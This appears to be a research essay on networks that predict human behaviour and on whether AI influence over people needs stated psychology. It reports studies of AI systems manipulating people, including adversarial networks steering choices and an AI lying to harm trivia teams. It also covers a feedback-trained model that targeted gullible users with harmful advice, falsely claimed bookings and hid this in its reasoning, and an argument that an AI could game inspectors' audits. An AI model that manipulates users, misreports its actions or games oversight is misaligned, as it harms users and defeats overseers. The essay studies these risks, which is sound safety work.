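Suppose half the players in the training games are beginners and half are masters. In some position, beginners blunder away the queen 40% of the time and masters 2% of the time. A network that can't distinguish the two groups does best by giving the blunder a probability of 21%, and encoding whether the player blunders then takes about 0.74 bits on average. If the network can distinguish them, the average falls to 0.56 bits. Training adjusts the weights to reduce this average, so it favours internal states that separate beginners from masters.

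Earlier moves help to tell them apart. If *k* is the kind of player, a good prediction is

*P*(move | game so far) = Σ *P*(move | position, *k*) *P*(*k* | game so far)

where the sum covers both kinds of player. Suppose the player has already blundered once in a position like this one. The probability that they are a beginner rises from 50% to 0.40/(0.40 + 0.02), or about 95%, and the probability of a similar blunder next time rises from 21% to about 38%. A network doesn't have to carry out this calculation step by step, but the closer it gets to the result, the better it predicts.

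### A network that estimates skill

Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, trained two small transformers on 16 million games from Lichess, an online chess site. The models learned to predict each game's moves, written as text, one character at a time. Their vocabulary had only the 32 characters needed to write chess moves, and the text didn't include the players' ratings.

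Chess players have an Elo rating, a number that goes up when they win and down when they lose. Karvonen trained a linear probe to estimate White's rating from the activations between turns 25 and 35. Its average error was 150 points, compared with 215 for a probe on a network with random weights. Most of the players had ratings between 1550 and 1900, so guessing near the middle of that range could get fairly close.

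He therefore gave the probe the easier task of separating players rated below 1550 from players rated above 2050, which gave a clearer result. The probe was right 90.5% of the time on the larger network. It was right 69.3% of the time on the network with random weights, probably because such a network still passes on some information about the moves it takes in. The difference of about 21 points is a better measure of what training added than the 90.5%.

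To find out whether the network uses this information, Karvonen averaged its activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average for 2,000 games by weak players. He then added or subtracted this difference, the skill vector, while the network played against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a chess program. Subtracting the vector cut the larger network's score from 69.6% to 11.9%, but this alone would be weak evidence because many disturbances make a network play worse. Adding it raised the score only slightly, to 72.3%.

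The result was clearer in games that began with 20 random moves. The unaltered network scored 16.7% from these positions, and adding the vector raised this to 43.2%. Karvonen thinks the network continues such a game as weak players would, because the moves so far look like theirs. Consistent with this, his probe classified 99.4% of 4,000 randomly started games as low-skill.

The network therefore contains information about skill and probably uses it. But a score against Stockfish measures how well the network plays, not how well it predicts people. A more direct test would compare the altered network's predictions with real players' moves. Adding the vector should make the predictions fit strong players better and weak players worse. The probe may also be detecting the overall level of the game rather than one player's skill, because chess sites usually pair people with similar ratings. Games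 between a beginner and a master would help distinguish the two.

### Predicting a mistake without making it

Maia-2, another network that predicts human moves, receives the players' ratings along with the position, so it doesn't have to work out how strong they are. This makes it useful for studying why a network predicts a blunder. The network may fail to detect the threat, or it may detect the threat and predict that the player will miss it.

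In *Playing Dumb*, Jiao, Eilender and colleagues (2026) collected over a million chess positions in which Maia-2 predicts a blunder at the lowest rating and the best move at higher ones. They trained probes to detect 172 concepts, such as a threat to a particular piece. The probes were about 96% accurate on average, and their accuracy barely changed with the rating.

The researchers then retrained only the last layer, which turns activations into move predictions, to choose the best move. On new positions with the rating set below 1200, the model chose the best move 82.8% of the time, up from 14.4%. The figure was still 80.0% when they trained the layer only on activations from the highest rating. They trained a separate layer for each concept, and these layers did much worse on positions that involved other concepts, so the training hadn't just made the model better at chess overall.

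Maia-2 therefore seems to keep information about a threat while predicting that a weak player will ignore it. Its design makes this likely, because it extracts the main features of the board before the rating has any effect, and its later layers add to those features without erasing them. Jiao and colleagues say they haven't ruled out other ways the rating affects its moves. But anyone who judged Maia-2's knowledge of chess by its moves at a low rating would underestimate it. Its knowledge of people is in how the rating changes the predicted move, which a probe for chess concepts wouldn't find.

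### Thinking time, resignation and the clock

Chess players also reveal something about themselves by when they hesitate and when they resign. Zhang, Jacob and colleagues (2024), in *Human-Aligned Chess with a Bit of Search*, trained a network called Allie on 91 million fast games to predict players' moves, thinking times and resignations. Its predicted thinking times correlated with the real ones at 0.70. It resigned in 86.4% of the positions where the human player did, and in only 0.1% of the others.

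Allie could produce these results by learning that people recapture a piece quickly and take longer in crowded positions, so the results don't show that it represents anything like deliberation. People who played against it complained that it sometimes took a long time to move when only one move was reasonable.

Allie doesn't take the remaining time into account. In *Temporal Conditioning for Human Behavioral Cloning in Chess*, Dziwniel and Lu (2026) trained two nearly identical networks, one with information about the clock and one without. People blundered in 11.6% of positions where they had less than 5% of their time left. Moves sampled from the network with clock information were blunders in 11.4% of those positions, compared with 9.5% for the other network. When the researchers gave the first network the same positions but changed its inputs to indicate plenty of time and a relaxed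 pace, its blunder rate fell to 9.0%.

This network's predictions depend on the fact that people make more mistakes when they are short of time. A psychology textbook could state that fact, but the network has no way to state it. The experiment is good evidence that the predictions depend on time pressure because only the clock information changed while the board stayed the same.

### How little is enough?

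A much simpler method can also estimate skill. Zhong, Huang and Greenberg (2025), in *Predicting Human Chess Moves*, divided games into seven groups by the players' average rating and built a 5-gram model for each, which is essentially a table of how often each move follows the previous four. These models have no representation of the board or the rules, so they can predict illegal moves.

To classify a new game, they chose the group *k* with the lowest total surprisal,

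*S_k* = −Σ log₂ *P_k*(*mᵢ* | *mᵢ₋₄*, …, *mᵢ₋₁*)

where *mᵢ* is the *i*th move and *P_k* is the probability from that group's table. Using each player's first eight moves, this method chose the right group 31.7% of the time, compared with 14.3% for guessing. With 50 moves from each player, its accuracy fell to 26.8%. For the strongest group it fell from 43.3% to 15.3%, so the tables seem to recognise these players mainly by their openings.

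We can't compare 31.7% with Karvonen's 90.5%, because choosing among seven neighbouring groups is much harder than separating two groups 500 points apart. But the tables show that a successful skill probe may be detecting something as simple as which openings are popular at each level. *Accelerating Skill Assessment in Chess* (2026) mentions other simple methods, such as measuring how far a player's moves fall short of the best ones. Researchers should compare a probe with methods like these as well as with a random network.

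Davies's idea of a causal common factor suggests that a network with a model of the player, and not just statistics of the moves, should have a single state that affects many kinds of prediction. Zhong and colleagues' system has such a state, because the chosen group determines which table predicts the next move. But its designers built that state in, and the tables are of little use for sequences of moves that nobody has played before. Karvonen's skill vector is better evidence of a model that extends beyond the record, because it improved play after 20 random moves, in positions that were almost certainly new to the network.

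The same experiment suggests, though, that the state may represent how poor the moves have been rather than who made them, because even weak players don't move at random. Researchers could test this by comparing games with the same average quality of moves but different kinds of mistakes, such as games played by beginners with plenty of time and by masters in a hurry.

Some networks use more than a player's skill level to predict moves. In *Otter*, Kumar S (2026) found that adding the last 20 moves raised prediction accuracy by 5.24 percentage points over a version that used only the position. Some of this gain may not come from information about the player, since recent moves also show what plan is under way. *Matilda* (2026) reviews clearer evidence that networks can learn about individuals. In one study, a network could recognise players from their games, and in another, about 20 games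 were enough to start predicting a particular person's moves. A rating alone couldn't identify an individual, because many players share it.

### Choices in psychology experiments

*A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (2025) describes Centaur, which learned from a much broader record. Its developers fine-tuned Llama 3.1 70B on more than 10 million choices that over 60,000 people made in 160 psychology experiments. Each training example describes one person's session in words, and Centaur predicts the person's choices. It generally predicted new participants' choices better than models that psychologists had designed for particular tasks.

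Centaur's developers see it as a step towards a unified theory of cognition. According to *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026), they take its success at reproducing behaviour as a sign that it shares something with the mechanisms of human thought. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) objects that Centaur proposes no mechanisms and would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, which makes it a model of behaviour without cognition. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality* (2026) argues that Centaur has the same task in all 160 experiments, continuing a story about a participant.

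*Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) reports that Centaur predicted people's choices well but, when simulating a participant, struggled to reproduce typical human behaviour, such as switching to another option some time after it has become the better one. This can happen even with a simple rule. If someone makes 100 choices and switches once, the rule "same as last time" correctly predicts 98 of the last 99 choices, because each prediction uses the person's actual previous choice. But a simulated participant who followed this rule would never switch.

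Some researchers suspected that Centaur relied on such shortcuts. To investigate, Oh and Gobet (2026), in *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, fine-tuned 14 smaller models on the same data. They then replaced what participants saw and the feedback participants received with generic text, but left participants' earlier choices in place. The models lost 75.7% of the information they had learned and did worse than chance, so they can't have been relying on earlier choices alone. Part of the loss may come from the generic text itself, which was unlike anything the models had trained on.

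Oh and Gobet also found that a 0.6-billion-parameter model matched Centaur on new participants in familiar experiments. But on 18 experiments outside the training data, only three of the 14 fine-tuned models beat a 14-billion-parameter model without this fine-tuning. They conclude that the fine-tuned models can estimate how predictable people's choices are in the kinds of experiment the models were trained on, but aren't theories of cognition.

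The dispute about cognition matters less to someone who wants an AI without knowledge of people, because a model of people's behaviour can predict what they will do even if it doesn't model their cognition.

Researchers can sometimes put into words a regularity that Centaur only predicts. In one experiment, people chose between two products after seeing ratings from four experts, some more reliable than others. Another language model, DeepSeek-R1, suggested that people pick the product with more positive ratings and use the most reliable expert to break ties. Centaur fitted the choices much better than this rule. Its developers looked at the choices that only Centaur had predicted and found that people sometimes preferred the product with fewer positive ratings if a more reliable expert liked it. They changed the rule to a weighted average of the two strategies, and it then fitted as well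 as Centaur. Centaur may not use this rule, but the regularity that the first rule missed was simple enough to state.

*Sparks of In Silico Cognitive Science* (2026) reports that theories based on Centaur's simulated choices can also hold for people. Its experiments used a similar task with independent choices and no feedback, which avoids the situations where Centaur is known to behave least like a person.

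### Authors of ordinary text

Text also records what people did, and the next word depends on who is writing. In 2017, Alec Radford and colleagues trained a network to predict the next character of Amazon reviews. A simple probe of the network then classified reviews as positive or negative more accurately than the best existing methods, although nobody had trained the network to do this.

Larger models can infer much more about an author. Robin Staab and colleagues (2023) gave GPT-4 comments by Reddit users and asked it to guess traits such as their location, age and income. Its first guess was right about 85% of the time. One example comment complains about waiting for a "hook turn", a traffic manoeuvre associated with Melbourne.

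Staab and colleagues tested whether GPT-4 can state these traits when asked, but not whether it uses them when it writes. Yida Chen and colleagues (2024) came closer to testing whether a model uses them. They trained probes to read a user's age, gender, education and social class from the activations of a Llama 2 chat model. When they changed the activations along the probes' directions, the model's answers changed. A model can therefore adapt its answers to an estimate of the user that it never mentions.

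### Checking a network that can't answer

Karvonen's networks, Maia-2 and Allie, like the imagined chess network, can't answer questions in words, so their failure to answer is no evidence of what they have or haven't learned about players.

Removing labels from the training data doesn't guarantee that a model won't learn what they recorded. Karvonen's chess networks estimated players' ratings without ever receiving them, because the moves reflect the players' skill. Removing the clock had more effect in Dziwniel and Lu's study, because the board reveals much less about the time left.

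The designer can test the network's predictions by finding games in which weak and strong players reached the same position by different moves. If the network predicts different next moves in ways that match what those players did, it is using information from the earlier moves that helps to distinguish the players. Equal predictions wouldn't show that the network has learned nothing about people, because a network that receives only the current position can still learn which mistakes people commonly make. So she should also check whether it predicts human mistakes better than a weakened chess program does.

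If the network passes these tests, a researcher can use probes to look for information about players that the network didn't use in the tests. If she finds some, she can intervene on it to test whether it affects the network's predictions in other positions. She should run the same tests on a network that learned only from games between chess programs. If a "player's skill" appears there too, the tests are probably detecting the strength of the play and not knowledge of people.

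## Whether influence over people requires stated psychology

A system that predicts people may also be able to steer them, which is a major argument for building AI without any model of people. Asking systems questions about people could screen out dangerous ones only if steering required declarative psychology, meaning general textbook statements about how people think, feel and decide. But small networks that can't read or write a sentence have steered people in experiments.

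### The argument against human models

In *Thoughts on Human Models*, Kumar and Garrabrant use "human model" to mean anything a system learns about what people prefer, approve of or do. They claim that "human modelling is very close to human manipulation in design space". For example, a programming error might make an advanced system pursue something its designers didn't intend. If the system also had a good psychological model of the designers, it could use that model to work out which mistakes they make and which loopholes they overlook.

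Kumar and Garrabrant also argue that audits are less independent when an AI has models of humans. In their example, an AI designs a city's transit system and people inspect the design before anyone builds it. Suppose half of the AI's designs are good, and the inspectors approve 90% of the good ones and 10% of the bad ones. Then 90% of approved designs are good. If the AI has learned what the inspectors look for, the inspectors might approve 60% of the bad designs, and only 60% of approved designs would be good. Kumar and Garrabrant compare such an AI to a student who studies past tests instead of the material.

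Leaving human models out of a system reduces this problem but doesn't remove it. Engineers who reject a flawed design and rebuild the system still select for systems whose flaws they can't see. Kumar and Garrabrant think this selection is weaker because it happens only between versions of the system.

Critics reply that ordinary predictors of human behaviour look harmless. A police analyst might fit a simple statistical model to old cases to predict which crimes detectives will solve, and nobody would worry that this model is close to planning the perfect crime. Garrabrant has since explained that he means closeness from an overseer's point of view. Someone who looks inside a powerful system and finds it reasoning about people will struggle to tell whether it is helping or manipulating them, but reasoning about physics should be easier to recognise as harmless. The police model doesn't contradict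 this version of the claim, because it has only a few weights and anyone can read them.

Another objection is that keeping a system from modelling people means giving up some oversight. When people judge only a system's results, such as how fast a chip runs, their feedback reveals little about them. If they also judge how the system reasons, as many safety proposals require, their feedback reveals much more, and the system will probably learn some of it. Whether this oversight is worth keeping depends on how well it works, and someone who doubts that overseers could ever recognise manipulation will think little is lost by giving it up.

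Kumar and Garrabrant don't present their arguments as decisive. They concede that a system without human models may be hard to put to good use, and that even abstract puzzles contain traces of the people who set them.

### Turning a predictor into a controller

The police model would be more worrying if someone used it to train a second system to change what detectives do. *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making* (Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan, 2020) used a similar method to change people's choices in simple games.

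Dezfouli and colleagues fitted a recurrent network, which updates an internal state after every step, to records of people playing a game. They then froze this network and used it as a simulated player to train a second network, the adversary, by reinforcement learning. Finally, they had the adversary play against new people. The networks fitted to people had only 3 to 10 units, according to the paper's supplement.

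In one game, people repeatedly chose between two squares and saw a smiling face if their choice earned a reward and a sad face if it didn't. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would give a reward. It tried to make people prefer a target square, but had to assign exactly 25 rewards to each square over the whole game. The researchers fitted the simulated player to data from 484 people and tested the adversary on 157 others, who chose the target square 70% of the time. They compared this with the 50% that equal rewards might suggest, not with a group who received randomly timed rewards.

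The adversary succeeded by assigning rewards to the target square when the person was likely to choose it, and using up the other square's rewards when the person was unlikely to see them. Suppose that in 100 trials someone chooses the target 70 times and gets 20 rewards, and chooses the other square 30 times and gets 3. The target then seems to give a reward 29% of the time and the other square 10%, although each was assigned 25 rewards.

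Another game tested self-control. People pressed a key when they saw a common shape and had to hold back when they saw a rare one, which appeared on 10% of 350 trials. The adversary could choose only the order of the shapes and received no information about the person's responses. The researchers fitted the simulated player to 770 people who saw the shapes in random order. The 139 people who faced the adversary made 11.7 errors on average, compared with 9.5 under random order, an increase of about 23%. The adversary had moved more of the rare shapes towards the end, where people are more likely to press by mistake.

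The last game was about trust. In each of ten rounds, a person received 20 units of money and could invest some of it with the adversary. The researchers tripled the investment, and the adversary decided how much to repay. They fitted the simulated player to 232 people who had received random repayments, then trained one adversary to maximise its own earnings and another to equalise both sides' earnings. They tested the selfish adversary on 209 people and the fair one on 155. The selfish adversary earned significantly more than the fair one or a random partner, and the fair one left a significantly smaller gap in earnings.

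Higher earnings alone don't show influence in this game. If a person invested 10 units every round however much was repaid, an adversary that repaid nothing would earn 300 units and one that repaid half would earn 150. The selfish adversary's strategy is better evidence. The adversary made large repayments early on, which encourages people to invest, then cut them sharply and repaid nothing in the last round.

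All these effects were measured on people, and the networks had no way to represent a sentence about them. The adversaries exploited patterns in behavior without stating them, though the researchers could put some of these patterns into words, for example that people make more mistakes late in a dull task.

These results also support Kumar and Garrabrant's claim in the argument about harmless predictors, at least for narrow games. Each simulated player began as an ordinary predictor, fitted to people whom nobody was trying to manipulate. Its weights did not change when it became part of a system that steers people. But this required a second network with a reward for steering, and the police model has no such network.

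### Learning to influence from recordings

Hong, Levine and Dragan (2023), in *Learning to Influence Human Behavior with Offline Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents using only recordings of people playing a game together, without the kind of simulated person the adversaries practised on. The game was a version of *Overcooked*, in which two players share a kitchen and deliver soups.

For one experiment, they recorded 25 long games and then changed the scoring, so that a soup was worth twice as much if the agent's human partner delivered it, or if it contained only tomatoes. The agent learned by estimating the long-term value *Q* of each action *a* in each state *s*:

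*Q*(*s*, *a*) = *r* + *γ* max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*)

where *r* is the immediate reward, *s′* is the state that follows, *γ* is slightly less than 1, and the maximum is over the next actions *a′*. In some recordings, a player puts a plate down by mistake. In others, a player picks up a nearby plate and delivers a soup. Suppose a plate beside the partner is worth 10 points on average because of what partners then do. With *γ* = 0.99, putting a plate there is worth 9.9 points, even if it earned nothing in the recordings where someone did it.

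The trained agent put plates near its partner. In one game, the person dropped the onion they were carrying, picked up the plate and served the soup. The researchers checked that no recorded player had used this strategy. With 10 human partners, the agent scored higher than agents that only imitated the recorded players.

In another experiment, the agent also learned a short list of numbers that summarised its partner's recent behaviour and helped predict what would happen next. The agent blocked the way to the onions while its partner seemed to be heading for them, and stopped once the partner turned to the tomatoes. To check that the agent was influencing people and not just playing well, Hong and colleagues paired all their agents with a program that always fetched onions. The agents scored about the same with the program, so this agent's advantage with people probably came from changing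 what they did.

Scores also rose between the first and last 100 steps of each game with a person. The researchers take this as further evidence of influence, but it is weaker because soups take time to prepare and people may get better at the game anyway. Although the experiment is small, it shows that an agent can discover a way to influence people that nobody demonstrated or described to it.

### A psychological theory against a neural network

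*Learning to Lie* (Musaffar, Gokhale et al., 2025) came closest to comparing stated with unstated psychology. In the experiment, 25 teams of three students answered 25 rounds of trivia questions with an AI assistant. After discussing their answers, team members divided points among themselves and the AI, and the team kept the points it had given to whoever was right. In ten rounds, the AI was right 75% of the time. In the other 15, it chose when to lie in order to harm the team.

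To plan its lies against 12 of the teams, the AI used a theory of trust written as a formula. After *nₛ* right answers and *n_f* wrong ones, the average trust in a teammate is

(1 + *wₛnₛ*) / (2 + *wₛnₛ* + *w_f n_f*)

before the model rescales each person's trust to add up to 1. The weights *wₛ* and *w_f* determine how strongly people react to success and failure. If both are 1, eight right answers and two wrong ones give a trust of 75%, and another wrong answer lowers it to 69%. Against the other 13 teams, the AI used a small neural network that had learned from data how people divide their points.

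The neural network predicted the division of points better than the formula did. The AI that used the network lowered scores significantly compared with both the first ten rounds (*p* < 0.01) and the attack based on the formula (*p* < 0.05). The formula-based attack had no significant effect (*p* = 0.12).

This result makes it hard to argue that an attacker needs a theory it can state, but it doesn't show that unstated models are better for influencing people. The two attacks also had different rewards, and the AI planned to the end of the game with the formula but only five rounds ahead with the network. The formula is a very simple theory, and it predicted how people divided their points less accurately than assuming that everyone gets an equal share. The researchers didn't include an AI that lied equally often at random, so some of the damage may have come from having a bad adviser, regardless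 of what it knew about trust.

### Simulated users and real feeds

Developers sometimes train language models on users' ratings, which rewards a model directly for what people do. In *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct to get a thumbs-up in four kinds of conversation. The model learned to encourage drug use when users wanted encouragement, and to claim it had booked a ticket when the booking had failed.

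When only 2% of users in therapy-like conversations rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give those users harmful advice and behaved normally with the rest. It often did no worse than the original model on standard tests for flattery and toxic language. When the researchers gave trained models a hidden place to reason, the models mostly wrote justifications for whatever training had rewarded. An auditor reading that reasoning would rarely have found a statement that the model was manipulating someone.

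But other language models played all the users. The researchers decided which users would reward bad advice and gave them background descriptions that hinted they were gullible. The study shows that a model can learn through training to exploit a weakness in whatever provides the reward, but not how many people have such a weakness or how easily a model could recognise those people. Llama's training data also included a great deal about psychology, so the study can't separate stated from unstated knowledge.

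A social media feed that ranks posts by engagement needs only an estimate of how likely each user is to respond to each post, which it can learn from past clicks. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) describes an experiment in which researchers randomly assigned active users of X to a chronological feed or the platform's own feed for seven weeks. Switching to the platform's feed increased engagement and made users' political opinions more conservative. Switching away from it had no comparable effect, partly because users kept following the conservative activists they had found there. Neither switch changed how hostile users were to the other political side.

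That experiment measured a change in people's opinions. However, the posts were written by people, including political activists who presumably know how to persuade. The feed can pass on the effects of their psychological knowledge without containing any itself. *Counterfactual assessment* also estimates that a chronological feed would reduce retweets by about 1.5 per user, but this figure comes from a simulation.

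*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (2026) measured the effects of five alternative ranking methods on 9,386 users and found significant effects on polarisation, positive experiences and time spent on the platforms. *Rewarding Engagement and Personalization in Popularity-Based Rankings Amplifies Extremism and Polarization* (2025) cites experiments in which moving hostile political posts up or down a feed raised or lowered hostility between parties. In these studies, people decided what the feed should promote. The results are good evidence that a feed can influence its users, but not that a system rewarded for engagement would learn to produce the same effects by itself.

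*Using LLM Agents to Evaluate Prosocial Interventions on Social Media Platforms* (2026) uses language models in place of human users. The models responded to 85% of ordinary posts at the top of the feed but only 0.7% of those at position 10 or lower. These figures describe only the language models until someone compares them with real users' behaviour.

### What influence requires

We can derive the conditions for learned influence from the problem that Dezfouli and colleagues' adversary had to solve. Let *mₜ* be what a system shows a person at step *t*, and *aₜ* what the person does next. The system learns to choose each *mₜ* so as to maximise

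*J* = E[Σ *R*(*aₜ*)]

where *R* is the reward and the person's response *aₜ* follows the probabilities

*P*(*aₜ* | *m*₁, …, *mₜ*, *a*₁, …, *aₜ₋₁*)

To do this, the system needs information about *P*, which it can get from a record of human responses or by trying things out and recording what people do. *R* must depend on those responses, because otherwise training will not favour one effect on people over another. *mₜ* must also reach people and affect what they do. *P* can be a network with three units, since the problem does not require it to take the form of sentences.

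The experiments give some support to each condition. Dezfouli and colleagues trained a second adversary for the two-squares game on a standard learning algorithm instead of on human data. Against the simulated people, it steered 58.1% of choices to the target, compared with 76.4% for the adversary trained against them, so the record of human responses made a large difference. The reward mattered too, since the selfish and fair adversaries in the trust game learned from the same record but treated people very differently. The channel can be narrow. Each smiling or sad face carries at most one bit, so 100 trials carry no more than about 12 characters of plain text.

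A system can sometimes influence people by accident, without meeting all three conditions. *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception* reports that small changes to images, designed to fool image classifiers, also shifted how people classified the images, though far less. The reward did not include human responses. The conditions describe when to expect training to produce influence, so they don't rule out accidental effects like this one.

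Designers can also meet the conditions without noticing. Suppose a chip-design network has never received human text, but its training rewards designs that engineers approve. The approvals are a record of human responses, the reward depends on them, and the designs reach the engineers. The network could learn what engineers fail to check. If a physical simulation scored the designs instead, the reward wouldn't depend on anyone's judgement, leaving only the weaker selection between versions.

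### Why expert-level persuasion doesn't settle the question

The strongest measured influence comes from large language models. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In one, people rated their agreement with a policy before and after a text conversation. AI systems raised agreement by 4.6 percentage points more than elite debaters did, even though the debaters had chosen the issues and prepared for about eight hours. In another, AI was more than three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations for Save the Children.

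This doesn't tell us whether influence requires stated psychology, because these models already have stated psychology. They learned from textbooks as well as from records of what people wrote and did, and they can answer questions about persuasion. The researchers also told the AI to persuade by providing information, a strategy that earlier research had found to work best, so the prompt contained at least one useful generalisation about people in words.

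Much of the AI's advantage may have little to do with understanding people. The debaters took about 95 seconds to write a message of about 54 words, while the AI wrote 294 words almost instantly. When the researchers limited the AI to human length and speed, it only matched debaters who had received extra coaching, so it had some skill at persuasion besides speed. But it is unclear whether that skill depends on the psychology it can state. Saxena and colleagues found that models that can state what a character knows often fail to use that knowledge when predicting the character's behaviour.

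### What stated psychology might add

A small network trained as an adversary in the two-squares game would need new records and new training to be useful in the trust game. Hong and colleagues' agents coped with new scoring rules, but in the same kind of kitchen. A general statement, such as "people invest more after a generous repayment", might help a system in a negotiation it had never practised, if it could apply the statement.

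Stated psychology might also allow influence without trial and error. A system that learns from people's responses has to make mistakes on someone, unless it has good records to learn from. Those mistakes give overseers a chance to notice what it is doing. A system that could work out an approach from general principles might succeed on its first attempt. The models in Hackenburg and colleagues' study were persuasive without any training on the responses collected there. Their persuasiveness could come from statements in textbooks, unstated patterns in millions of recorded arguments, or both.

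To separate these, researchers would need a regularity that is not already in a language model's training text. They could invent a new game, train a small network to steer people in it, and describe in words what the network exploits. They would then give one copy of a language model the description, a second copy the records of people's choices, a third both, and a fourth neither. Each copy would try to steer new participants in the original game and in an altered version, perhaps with three squares and different rewards. A fifth copy, given a false description of the same length, would show whether even a false description helps.

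The main measure would be how many people each copy must practise on to reach a given effect. Suppose that in the altered game, the copy with only records needs 200 people to get 65% of choices onto the target, and the copy with both records and the description needs 80. By Ebbinghaus's measure, the description would give savings of 60%. The researchers should also ask the copy with only records to describe the regularity, because it may have worked out the description by itself.

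Such an experiment would need about 141 people per copy in each game to detect a 5-point difference between two copies 80% of the time, if the proportion of target choices varies between people with a standard deviation of 15 percentage points (2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 15²/5²). If the description helped only in the altered game, this would suggest that stated psychology mainly helps with transfer. If it helped in neither game, the model may have been unable to apply the description, so the researchers would need to check that the model can use it to predict people's choices.
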